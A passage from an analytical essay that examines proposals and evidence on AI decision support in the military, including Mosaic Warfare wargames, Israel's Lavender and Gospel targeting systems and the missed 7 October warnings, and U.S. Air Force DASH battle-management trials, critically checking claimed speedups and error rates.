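More connections can also overload a commander with information. In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) propose that people at different levels should deliberately receive different amounts of information. Matei is a professor of communication at Purdue University, and Reed is a U.S. Army intelligence warrant officer. They cite a review of research on information overload, which found that decisions improve as people receive more information, but get worse beyond a certain point.

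The scheme has two stages. In condensation, software turns video, messages and reports into structured records that link people, places, units and events. In distillation, other software searches those records for answers to questions the commander has set and sends down only those answers, while headquarters keeps the full picture. In Matei and Reed's example, a battalion commander who would otherwise receive forty updates about collapsed bridges gets one message saying that the main supply route is compromised and recommending an alternative within four hours.

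In one version, taken from French researchers, a commander and staff choose three to five questions. For simple ones, such as whether a bridge is damaged, an alert goes out automatically. People and software work together on harder ones, such as whether the enemy's posture has changed. Staff officers check the alerts and adjust the thresholds that trigger them.

The result then depends on which questions the software is given. At Uruzgan, software that reported on the three points the rules required might well have passed on the analysts' message that the convoy seemed to be leaving, which would have been a real improvement. But it would have had no reason to suggest that the passengers were ordinary travellers, because nobody had asked about that. Condensing can also remove doubt, as it did when the six headquarters dropped the word "probably" in the truck example. A summary that reads "route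 compromised" doesn't show whether it is based on thirty reports or one blurred photograph.

To evaluate the scheme, Matei and Reed want the Army to measure how many reports arrive each minute, how long software takes to make them usable, how long each step from detection to action takes, and how often commanders adopt the software's recommendations. The step times would show where the bottleneck is. The adoption rate is a poor measure of trust, because a commander who accepts 95 of 100 recommendations may have excellent software or may be relying on it too readily. Matei and Reed mention this second problem, known as automation bias, but none of their four measures would detect it.

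In *Modernizing Military Decision-Making*, published on the defence website War on the Rocks, Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse (2025) argue for new software at U.S. European Command, where all three work. They complain that CJADC2 and similar projects concentrate on the kill chain. Striking a target requires a handful of conditions, such as legal approval and a suitable aircraft, but most of a senior commander's decisions are more like committing a reserve force, which can depend on hundreds.

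Their answer begins with a planning tool called the decision support matrix, a set of "if, and, then" conditions. For example, if two enemy brigades cross the border, and the port is open, and the reserve has five days of fuel, then the commander sends the reserve. Ten months before they wrote, staff officers tracked these conditions by hand in PowerPoint. The command has since connected the matrix to live data that it draws from more than 150 sources through the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir.

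If officers update a slide every twelve hours and the last condition comes true at a random moment, the commander learns of it six hours late on average. A live display would cut nearly all of that delay, but it would not shorten the discussion that follows or the three days a reserve might need to move. Quinn and colleagues say that decisions are getting faster but give no times. Their only estimate is that the command could save hundreds of staff hours a week on preparing reports.

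They also want everyone at the command to understand the situation without a briefing. That would free a lot of time, but a briefing also lets an officer say that a fuel figure is two days old or comes from an unreliable source. The display would have to show such doubts as clearly as the figure itself. They also want AI tools to issue follow-on orders, give tasks to subordinate units and adjust supply plans once a commander has approved a course of action. The proposal to inform commanders therefore also delegates some choices to machines.

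### When the links fail

A live display in a headquarters depends on its connections. Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) argue in *Mosaic Warfare* that many of those connections will fail in a war with China or Russia. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute, published the study. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that originated the mosaic warfare concept, paid for it.

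One proposal would replace some large, expensive units with many small ones that can combine in different ways. For example, a frigate and several unmanned boats might replace three destroyers. People would command these forces and machines would control them. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a radar on an island. The commander enters the task, its priority, the acceptable risk and an estimate of the enemy's strength. The software finds the units it can still contact, and the commander chooses which of them to make available. Each unit then "bids" for the task based on its distance, equipment and condition, as a ride-hailing app matches drivers to passengers. The software combines the bids into possible courses of action, and the commander picks one or changes the task and tries again.

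At first the software would support commanders' decisions. Clark and colleagues expect commanders to accept its recommendations more readily as they see it work well, and it might later issue the orders. Their argument for this proposal depends on several disputable claims.

Both proposals start from the claim that jamming will prevent a senior commander from seeing and directing forces across a whole theatre. Networks in Iraq never faced such jamming. Ukraine's Delta system has kept working at very large scale under Russian jamming, so the prediction may be too pessimistic, but Delta relies heavily on Starlink.

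They also hold that a plan built around a central headquarters cannot survive such losses. Whether it can depends on how much data has to travel. Matei and Reed claim that condensing information helps precisely where bandwidth is short, and a one-line warning can get through a link too weak for live video. But the condensing has to happen near the sensor, because headquarters cannot summarise drone video it does not receive. European Command's standard of live data would be the hardest to meet.

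Mission command would leave a junior officer who has lost contact to decide alone. Clark and colleagues think this would go badly because junior commanders have no planning staff, so they might make poor choices or fall back on habits and textbook tactics that an enemy can predict. This is a good reason to give them planning software, but it doesn't show that the software should assign the forces. A captain could use a tool that checks fuel and distances and still draw up the plan.

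The last claim is that the machine can plan well with whatever it can still reach. It would have no more information than the people beside it, and when contact drops it would use models to guess what other friendly units are doing. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had also lost most of its outside information, and its classification software added to the problem. Clark and colleagues would reduce this risk by having the software divide a force into cells that can still communicate internally, each with its own commander.

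### Three wargames

The institute tested the idea in three wargames set in about 2035. In the first, American forces evacuated civilians and supported the government in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In the second, they confronted a regional power attacking its neighbours, and in the third, they attacked a network of radars and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya. In each game, a "Traditional" team and a "Mosaic" team fought the same scenario with forces of roughly equal overall strength. To build the Mosaic force, the designers assumed that the Pentagon would redirect about $100 billion of future procurement.

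| | Traditional team | Mosaic team |
|---|---|---|
| Forces | Mostly large, multi-purpose units | Many more small units, often unmanned |
| Planning | People design the plans | Software offers three courses of action |
| Organisation | One team, arranged as it likes | A command cell and three planning cells, with more people in total |

The Mosaic cells issued orders sooner than the Traditional team, and their planning times varied less. They also launched more actions at once. In the third and hardest game, only the Mosaic team reached its objectives, after two of the three phases. It lost more units, but the platforms it lost cost less than a third as much as the Traditional team's.

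The games timed planning, the step most likely to favour the software. The teams differed in every row of the table, so the games can't show how much of the result came from the software. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the extra people may have helped the Mosaic team consider more tasks, and that a better planning tool might have sped up the Traditional team. RAND tested the force design separately in a Colonel Blotto game, a mathematical contest in which two sides divide their forces among several battlefields. Its *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* reports that a divided force could exploit weaknesses in a more concentrated one, even when platforms failed at random, though RAND wanted more complex and realistic games. If small units are an advantage in themselves, they may explain some of the Mosaic team's success.

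The enemy also followed a script, which umpires could change in response to the players, and a fixed mathematical model decided the outcome of each fight. A scripted enemy could not be confused, so the games could not test the central hope that a complicated attack would overwhelm an opponent's ability to make decisions. The games included jamming, but the designers assumed that at least one unit in each Mosaic force could periodically hear from its commander and that messages could then pass from unit to unit. The games therefore left out the worst of the communication failures that were supposed to make the Mosaic design necessary.

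The designers had described the software more candidly in OR/MS Today's *Mosaic wargame series* (2019), while the project was still under way, saying that the "controller" was a simple heuristic with no real artificial intelligence. They had prepared for the players to revolt against it, and were surprised when the players readily accepted its suggestions and even credited it with abilities it lacked. Teams that took a long time to choose lost up to 40 per cent of their fighting strength, so a force worth 100 points could fight as if it were worth 60 and lose to an enemy worth 70. In a few cases, a larger and better force did lose because of this penalty.

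That penalty makes the speed result hard to interpret. A player who stops to question a plan is penalized immediately, while faults in the plan affect the result only if the model includes them. The 2020 study treats the players' acceptance of the plans as evidence that commanders can learn to trust a machine. Their acceptance looks more like automation bias, since they trusted qualities that the designers knew were not there. The players did reject some plans and ask how unusual combinations of units would work, but the software couldn't tell them. Anyone who rejected all three options had to adjust the task and run it again, and the rules did not allow players to write their own plans.

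### The conveyor belt

Keeping a person in charge of a fast machine may be harder than *Mosaic Warfare* allows. *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, a 2024 essay by Hill and Gerras of the U.S. Army War College, takes its title from an episode of the American television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and her friend Ethel have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they start eating the chocolates and hiding them in their clothes. The supervisor finds no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

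Hill and Gerras attack the belief that people and machines working together will outperform either alone. They say that AI will fill the battlefield with fast, complex decisions at a pace people cannot control. People cannot control the speed of a missile in flight, but a force does control how fast its own software adds suggested targets to a list.

They then argue that people will become the bottleneck, and that delays will make each later decision more out of date. A force could add approvers or let software rank the queue. They reply that help is hard to find when everyone is overwhelmed. This is plausible in the first days of a large war, but less so in a long campaign.

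From there they predict that people will improvise. Approvers may bundle many recommendations into one approval, accept them without proper scrutiny, or change the software's settings so that it shows less detail and handles more cases alone. This is the most convincing part of the essay, and some evidence supports it. An Israeli officer who used Lavender, a program that suggested bombing targets in Gaza, described spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except a stamp of approval.

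Hill and Gerras reluctantly conclude that machines able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. The officer's account shows that a hurried check is nearly worthless, but it doesn't show that the machine does well without one. Removing him would save 20 seconds per target and leave every mistake in place. It is safer to conclude that a force must either slow the flow of targets until people can check them properly, or admit that it has delegated the choice to the machine and test it as strictly as that role requires.

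In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026), a research fellow at the Pentagon's National Defense University, tries to avoid the dilemma. Like the War College essay, hers starts from the claim that fighting across several domains now moves faster than unaided thought. She infers that the form of human control should change with the tempo and the risk of escalation. Sometimes a person would approve each action ("in the loop"), sometimes the machine would act while a person could stop it ("on the loop"), and sometimes people would keep shaping the machine's aims and thresholds ("near the loop").

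That flexibility would suit many Patriot engagements. But switching is also a decision, and everyone involved must know which arrangement applies at that moment. By Hawley's account, the order that led to the F/A-18 shootdown was an error of this kind, and frequent switching would create more chances for such errors. Annett describes no trial of her design, but she recommends that the Pentagon measure the quality of decisions, which the Mosaic games left to a simple model.

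### Cheaper predictions

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about people in *Artificial Intelligence in War*. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape under a tree is a rocket launcher. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much. Machine learning has made prediction cheaper, and when something becomes cheaper, the things used with it become more valuable, as cheap bread raises the demand for butter, so they expect human judgement to matter more in war.

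A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose hitting a real launcher is worth V, hitting something else costs C, and software gives a probability p that the target is a launcher. The expected value of a strike is

pV − (1 − p)C,

which is positive only when p is greater than C ÷ (V + C). If V is 1 and C is 2, the threshold is 67 per cent, and a launcher that the software rates at 80 per cent passes. If a clinic stands next door and C rises to 20, the threshold is 95 per cent and the same target fails. The software's prediction hasn't changed at all. (The numbers are invented, and the law forbids some strikes whatever the odds.)

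When people can fix V and C beforehand, they can make one judgement and let a machine apply it thousands of times. When the costs vary from building to building, somebody has to judge each case. Goldfarb and Lindsay combine this with the quality of the data:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement people can define beforehand | Automate (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
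| Difficult judgement | People and machines together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

Using Patriot against a heavy missile attack belongs under "Automate" in the table, and using it in Iraq in 2003, where identification of friendly aircraft worked very poorly, belongs under "Automation is risky".

The step about bread and butter is weaker than it looks, because judgement can become more valuable while people get less time to exercise it, as happens when software lengthens the queue of suggested targets. So Goldfarb and Lindsay can be right about the judgement a force needs, and Hill and Gerras about how much of it people will manage to supply.

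Software also makes prediction and judgement harder to tell apart. The Mosaic controller gave each course of action a score that depended partly on how important each task was to the players, which they set with sliders. Setting a slider is a judgement, but a player who looks only at the final score may not notice that a different setting would have ranked the plans differently.

Goldfarb and Lindsay add that an opponent will respond by changing the problem the machine has learned to solve, by feeding it false data, or by attacking the people who guide it with disinformation and moral controversy. They expect such wars to be longer and less decisive. A faster decision aid might win individual fights without ending the war sooner.

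### Leaving it to the junior officer

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect junior personnel, who see the local situation, to make more of the difficult judgements. This supports the older remedy of mission command, which needs few communication links and no new software. It would have suited Marcone, who chose his positions based on the roads without knowing which brigade was coming. But local commanders can also be misinformed, as in Uruzgan, where the captain had the authority to decide for himself and acted on false information.

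The best evidence in favour comes from the Mosaic wargames, whose designers were arguing against plain mission command. In the third game the Traditional team let its subordinate crewed units act more independently, which freed its planners from detailed tactics, and the gap in simultaneous actions narrowed. As losses mounted, tactics needed closer attention, and the team took so long over its fifth turn that it had no time to plan a sixth. Independence helped until the situation became difficult, which is also when Clark and colleagues expect junior leaders to most need the planning staff they lack.

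A better wargame could separate the three remedies. Live players would play the enemy, every team would have the same forces and number of people, and umpires would cut the links without warning. Some planned targets would be clinics or decoys, and the umpires would know which.

Better information would be worth funding if teams with condensed reports made more correct decisions than teams with ordinary ones, including decisions that depended on a fact nobody had asked about, and kept some of that lead when the links failed. The results would favour machine control if teams whose software assigned the forces did better than the others during the outages, and their commanders still rejected faulty plans that the umpires had planted. If junior officers with a clear aim and a paper map did about as well as either, the Army could spend more on training them.

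For comparison, the institute could rerun its third game with the Traditional team using the same controller. This would take very little work because the controller was a small program written in ordinary statistics software.

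## Israel, 2023: missed warnings and faster target lists

In 2023 the Israeli army had trouble acting on intelligence it already had and checking the targets its software proposed. For more than a year it had held a detailed copy of the plan that Hamas, the armed movement ruling Gaza, used to invade southern Israel on 7 October, but it had not prepared for such an attack. The invasion killed nearly 1,200 people. Within weeks, Israeli software had listed more targets in Gaza than officers could examine carefully.

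### The captured plan

Israeli intelligence had collected versions of the plan for years. The first reports of a scheme to break through the Gaza Division, which guards the border, came in 2016 and 2017, according to an army inquiry's early findings, described in the Arabic newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed. Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, learned of a battle plan in 2018 but did not think it realistic, according to its own investigation (Michigan Public, 2025). In May 2022 military intelligence obtained a fuller version, which the army called "Jericho Wall".

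The plan went far beyond anything that Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for Gaza, was preparing for. The command's most extreme scenario was several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, or about 70 attackers in two places, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. Around 5,000 people crossed on the day of the attack.

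In July 2022, Brigadier General Yaron Finkelman, then head of the army's Operations Division, ordered preparations for a war based on the plan, but nobody carried out the order. That November, a Southern Command document of about sixty pages included one page on a large above-ground attack, which it called a "raid".

### Who was never told

Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, first heard of Jericho Wall about two weeks into the war, although he had previously run both military intelligence and Southern Command. No officer mentioned it when he visited Southern Command in his first month as chief of staff. Shlomi Binder, who headed the Operations Division on 7 October, had never been briefed on it either, according to Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*, although Finkelman had given his order while holding the same post.

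Some senior officers who read the 2022 document thought the plan was new because they did not know that Israel had found the core of it in 2018. People familiar with the inquiry told Ynet that with the full history, Southern Command might have asked for more troops on the border. That is plausible, because an enemy who refines a plan for years is more likely to intend to carry it out. Better software could have prevented this particular failure, since a search that put the versions side by side would have shown how the plan had grown.

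### Warnings that people disbelieved

Only two or three junior non-commissioned officers in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. One of them, whom the inquiries call "V.", served in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. A paper from IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an e-mail in which V. told the Gaza Division's intelligence director and other senior officers that Hamas had practised the attack and that "it is no longer a plan only on paper".

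This warning reached the right office with supporting evidence. But the division's intelligence officer at the time of the attack, Lieutenant Colonel Amidror, reportedly rejected the scenario firmly (The Jerusalem Post, *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*). Most senior officers who discussed Jericho Wall thought it described the forces Hamas wanted to build. They believed Hamas feared Israel's response and wanted a long truce, and they focused most of their intelligence effort on its rockets.

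The army tried to test that belief. In September 2023 it set up "red teams", groups whose job is to argue against the accepted view. They were asked to look at mass protests along the border fence, and reported at the end of the month that the Hamas leader, Yahya Sinwar, was acting pragmatically and did not want escalation. Investigators later found that the protests had served as cover for planting explosives.

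A calculation with invented numbers shows why more evidence did so little. Suppose officers believe that one in a hundred unusual alerts in Gaza comes before an invasion, and a new report is five times as likely before an invasion as before an exercise. The report raises the odds of an invasion from 1:99 to 5:99, or about 5 per cent. If the officers had started at one in five, the same report would have raised their estimate to 56 per cent. But reinforcing a border can be justified even when an attack is unlikely. If being caught unprepared is 100 times as bad as moving troops, moving them is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 per cent, so a 5 per cent chance would justify it.

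### The last night

On the night of 6 October there were signs of preparations to launch rockets, and Hamas fighters were disappearing into tunnels. Shin Bet sent intelligence to the army in WhatsApp messages, and military intelligence did not escalate it properly, according to Zitun. Binder heard of unusual activity only at 02:30.

Finkelman, by then the head of Southern Command, took part in a telephone assessment at 03:00. In 2022 he had warned that Hamas might surprise Israel by disguising an attack as an exercise, or because Israel mistook Hamas's heightened alert for fear of an Israeli strike. On the call he made both mistakes. Quicker messages would have given everyone more time, but Finkelman knew the plan, heard about the alert and still found a harmless explanation for it.

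### What the inquiries now agree on

In February 2025 the army published its first main inquiries. One concluded that nobody had detected any sign of the attack beforehand, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". That is hard to reconcile with V.'s e-mail or with the inquiries' own count of at least ten warning signs in two years. Perhaps the investigators meant that nobody had predicted the date.

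A later panel under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed 25 inquiries and concluded instead that the information "could and should have led to an alert", according to JNS. Israel National News also reports that the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence. Ynet reports that the panel gave the inquiry into the last night before the attack a red rating, its worst. Roni Numa, another retired general, is leading a separate inquiry into Jericho Wall and had not finished it by July 2026. Its early findings also attribute the failure to how the intelligence was interpreted. The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel* notes that he has no mandate to recommend dismissals, and his inquiry does not cover the politicians.

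Numa also said he was amazed that serious people in some units thought a speech-to-text system could replace listeners who understood Arabic. Two former senior commanders went further in a Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald in December 2024. They thought Unit 8200's enthusiasm for AI was a significant reason Israel was surprised, because it had weakened a "culture of warning" in which junior analysts could take their concerns directly to top commanders. An experienced analyst who had uncovered Hamas's plans could not get a meeting with the unit's leaders in time.

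This may explain why some warnings were passed on poorly. It explains the disbelief less well, because Shin Bet, a separate agency, had dismissed the plan in 2018, before the reorganisation that the commanders complain about.

### Sariel's bottleneck

Yossi Sariel led that reorganisation. He took command of Unit 8200 in February 2021. That year he published *The Human-Machine Team*, written during a sabbatical in Washington, under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S.". *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, quotes the book's description of a "human bottleneck" that slows both the search for new targets and their approval.

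Sariel argued that an army collects more data than people can read, however many it assigns. A machine can learn what known militants have in common, such as changing phones every few months or sharing a WhatsApp group with another militant, and look for the same features in everyone else. He thought this could yield tens of thousands of targets in a war, and that people would still decide whether to attack each one.

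Producing targets was a real constraint before the new software. Analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources and keep the file up to date, and then a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. But an air force can run out because its analysts are slow or because few targets worth bombing are left, and software solves only the first problem.

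If people still decide on every target, a system that finds tens of thousands of them lengthens the queue for approval, unless the army adds approvers, sets most of the targets aside, or spends less time checking each one.

### Gospel and Lavender

Sariel's programme is best known for two systems. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) searches intercepted messages, satellite images and other data and suggests places to strike, such as tunnels, rocket launchers and buildings. Lavender, by +972 Magazine's account, gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", then alert an officer when a listed person goes home.

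+972 Magazine spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with these tools during the war. They said that after 7 October the army allowed strikes on Hamas fighters of any rank in their homes, which it had previously reserved for senior commanders. At its peak Lavender marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and found that 90 per cent had links to Hamas. From then on, the sources said, officers could adopt its lists without looking at the intelligence behind them. Officers still had to check that the target was a man, often by listening to his voice. A senior officer, "B.", spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day.

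Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, and the true number of errors may have been higher. The sample measured Lavender at one score threshold, but B. said that officers accepted lower scores on days without enough targets, which brought in police officers and civil defence workers. A lower threshold normally lets in more mistakes. The sample also tested whether a person was linked to Hamas, which would not catch cases where the target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. B. said that these cases accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes.

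### The army's account

The army denies most of this. In April 2024 it said that it did not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" (The Washington Times, 2024). It told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources (quoted in Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). In a longer description, which it was still updating in 2026, the army says that Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research and that neither tool can be the sole basis for a target (IDF, 2024). It says the analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides on each strike after weighing the expected harm to civilians.

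Officers who were proud of the tools had described them differently. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science centre gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a system that found "dangerous people" by comparing them with known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people made the final decisions. The system he described sounds much more like +972 Magazine's account of Lavender than like a database. In November 2023 the army said that Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

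The army may have described its rules accurately, since the officers were talking about what happened in practice. The officers are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts. The best support comes from a Washington Post investigation based on more than a dozen interviews. It confirmed that Lavender scored people, and found that at the start of the war the army cut the human-derived intelligence required for each Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked with no corroboration, and another source said that at times the only check was that the target was male. But the Post also reported that vetting took from three minutes to five hours, so B.'s 20 seconds was probably not typical of every team and every week. The army's inquiries, published in February 2025, cover the attack and the years before it, and do not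 settle how officers approved strikes afterwards.

### What sped up

Aviv Kochavi, chief of staff until January 2023, said that the army used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in a day. That would be a 730-fold increase. But Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in Gaza in 2014, which would have taken more than a century to produce at 50 a year. The old figure must cover only some kinds of target, probably those analysts compiled slowly in peacetime, and he was comparing it with wartime output.

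The number of targets struck rose far less. +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* gives totals for each operation, from which the daily averages can be calculated.

| Operation in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Average a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

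Even the rise in 2023 was due less to the software than it seems. Israel struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, or 537 a day, and averaged about 410 a day over the next thirty. According to the Post, the early strikes drew on a database the army had built over years, and the army used Gospel to refill it when it ran low. Gospel therefore seems to have let the army keep up a pace it had already reached, although some of the stored targets may also have come from Gospel.

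The time from spotting a person to striking him may not have shrunk much. B. said that the air force came at 05:00 and bombed all the houses his team had marked. Sometimes the target had already left, but nobody had checked again before the strike.

Once the lists were long, finding targets no longer limited the pace of attacks. "You have another 36,000 waiting," one officer said. Limits on civilian deaths then mattered more. B. said officers could at first accept 15 civilian deaths for each junior fighter. When the limit fell to five, B. said, attacks became very difficult because families were at home, and commanders later raised it again. Another officer said the army stopped bombing junior fighters after a week or two, mainly to save bombs.

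### Why the checks shrank

Checking all 37,000 names once would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, 1,850 hours at three minutes, and 185,000 hours at five hours. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If each spent eight hours a day only on checking, they could have finished the three-minute checks in a day and the five-hour checks in 77 days.

But the centre's staff only had to check the targets that the air force was about to hit. If 300 people worked eight hours each, they would have had 2,400 hours a day, enough to spend five hours on each of 429 targets. This estimate is generous, since not all of them were analysts and rejected files took time too, but it still suggests that the centre could have spent far longer than 20 seconds on each target. B. could have too, if "dozens" means sixty targets a day, since his checks would have taken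 20 minutes in total.

Pressure to produce more targets explains the short checks better than the arithmetic does. B. remembered his superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." A source in the target centre said its staff felt judged on how many targets they generated. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, suggests that automation bias and tired analysts also played a part. It argues that the tools would count as decision support even if +972 Magazine is wrong about how they create targets.

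The estimates of civilian harm were also hurried. A soldier told the Post that his unit used a formula for about fifty buildings in northern Gaza. The formula divided the number of phones connected to a nearby mast by the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the program showed green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. In a district where 1,000 people normally live, the program would show green if 250 phones were connected, even if each phone's owner had one child without a phone and 500 people were there. The soldier said that telephoning the residents would have been slower but more accurate.

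### Who set the thresholds

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think the earlier report that officers had only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. They cite Elizabeth Dwoskin's Post investigation, which only partly supports the first claim because it describes longer checks in many cases but also strikes with no corroboration.

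Their point about commanders is stronger. People decided that junior fighters were worth bombing at home, how many civilians could be killed with each one, and that an error rate of 10 per cent was acceptable. With stricter settings, the same software would have produced a shorter list and fewer deaths. B. and his colleagues also knew that the software made mistakes, so they weren't fooled in the way that automation bias implies. One said that the army treated the mistakes "statistically". Some preferred this approach, and B. trusted the software more than he would trust a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

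But the software made those decisions possible on this scale. In earlier wars, Israel could not have carried out an order to strike every junior member of Hamas, because it did not routinely track them and lacked their names and addresses. Because the software produced targets quickly, it was also tempting to lower the threshold when the list ran short. Analysts who needed days for each file could not have refilled the list that way. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army who favours military AI, told the Post that it was "a game-changer" for pace but that he did not think it was one for quality.

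Commanders did not choose all of the settings. One officer told +972 Magazine that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord", a decision he later saw as serious.

The army could check these accounts against its computer records, which should show how long each file stayed open and how often analysts rejected a suggestion. Its published description sets out the rules analysts must follow but includes neither figure.

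## Air Force and West Point experiments, 2025–2026

Unlike the Israeli army, the U.S. Air Force has published some figures on how long its staff take with and without software. In 2025 it held three trials in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, in which battle managers worked through simulated problems. Battle managers match aircraft and weapons to tasks during an operation. According to accounts of the trials, the software was 7 to 400 times as fast as people. Much of that range comes from differences in what the Air Force timed.

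### The three trials

Each trial lasted two weeks. Programmers from several companies and an Air Force team worked beside battle managers to write and test software for one part of the managers' job. The Air Force kept the problems unclassified so that the companies could take part.

DASH 1, in April 2025, dealt with how crews work out which responses are possible, permitted and worth making when something turns up, such as an enemy launcher or a friendly unit short of fuel. American and Canadian crews played one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software, according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). Deb Henley works in public affairs at an Air Force command and control wing, and most of the published figures come from her press releases.

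DASH 2 took place that summer, in July according to DefenseScoop, whose reporter watched part of it. Crews had to choose weapons for targets that had already been identified. A captain quoted by Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, explained that this is slow because a hard target may need one weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link to connect them. The results come from Henley (2025), in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, and from Major General Robert Claude's remarks to reporters, including those of Breaking Defense (2025).

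British personnel joined the Americans and Canadians for DASH 3 in September, and the task was to draw up whole courses of action. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports the results.

| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose a response | Match weapons to a target | Draw up a course of action |
| People alone | No time published | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
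| Software | Crew's average decision time cut seven-fold | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Quantity | More than twice as many problems answered, three times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options | No figure published |
| Quality | Errors "on par" with people's | Accuracy "on par" with people's | Up to 97% of plans viable, against 48% for people |

### Seven times or four hundred

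The 400-fold figure comes from DASH 2 and compares the time per plan. People took 320 seconds for each of their three plans, and the software took 0.8 seconds for each of its ten. In total, people took 16 minutes and the software took 8 seconds, a 120-fold difference. The 120-fold figure is more useful to a crew that needs one good plan, since the crew gains nothing from the software's speed on the other nine. Collins quotes Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director, as putting the gain at 16-fold, which would mean a wait of one minute. Ohlund may have been timing people as they used the software, or someone may have confused 16 minutes with 16 times.

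The claim of 30 times as many options doesn't fit the other numbers either. Ten plans is 3.3 times as many as three. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A thirtieth of that is more than 200, but a team working at the pace Claude described would have produced about 11. The Air Force must have been counting different teams or different things.

The release understates the gain in DASH 3. A drop from 19 minutes to less than one is a cut of more than 94 per cent, but Ohlund called the software "up to 90% faster". This looks more like carelessness than an attempt to oversell the software, but it means the figures are reliable only as rough estimates.

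DASH 1's seven-fold gain is the smallest of the three, but it is probably the best guide to what a crew would notice because it measures people and software working together. The DASH 2 and DASH 3 times cover only how long the software took to produce its output. In a later trial, in May 2026, the Air Force linked three tools into one workflow. The first identified what had turned up, the second matched weapons or other assets to it, and the third generated courses of action. A captain who took part, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), said that one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they completed five or six. The reported gain is therefore five- to seven-fold when the timing includes the human work.

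Even that may be generous. The captain was giving an impression after a week's practice, and Ohlund said the analysis was ongoing. In DASH 1 every crew used the software in its second scenario, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Practice is unlikely to make crews seven times as fast, but the Air Force could have controlled for it by having half the crews start with the software.

In DASH 1, throughput also rose much less than speed. If decision time had been the only limit, cutting it seven-fold would have let the crews handle seven times as many problems, but the reported increase was "more than twice". Either the scenario ran out of problems, or the crews spent much of their time on something else.

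### Who marked the plans

The Air Force graded the DASH 3 plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Henley's release doesn't define "viable and tactically valid" or mention whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The Air Force could easily have hidden this from them by leaving names off the typed plans.

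The releases also leave out how many people took part and how many plans the judges marked, and they cite no paper or dataset. If the score is the share of plans that passed, 97 per cent requires at least 29 plans, with one failure. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, a South Korean design for similar software, blame security rules and companies' commercial secrets for the shortage of public evaluations. Those reasons explain less for DASH, where the problems were unclassified and the Air Force didn't name the companies. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, ExecutiveGov's September 2026 article on the most recent trial, mentions data on the operators' workload but gives no figures for speed or quality.

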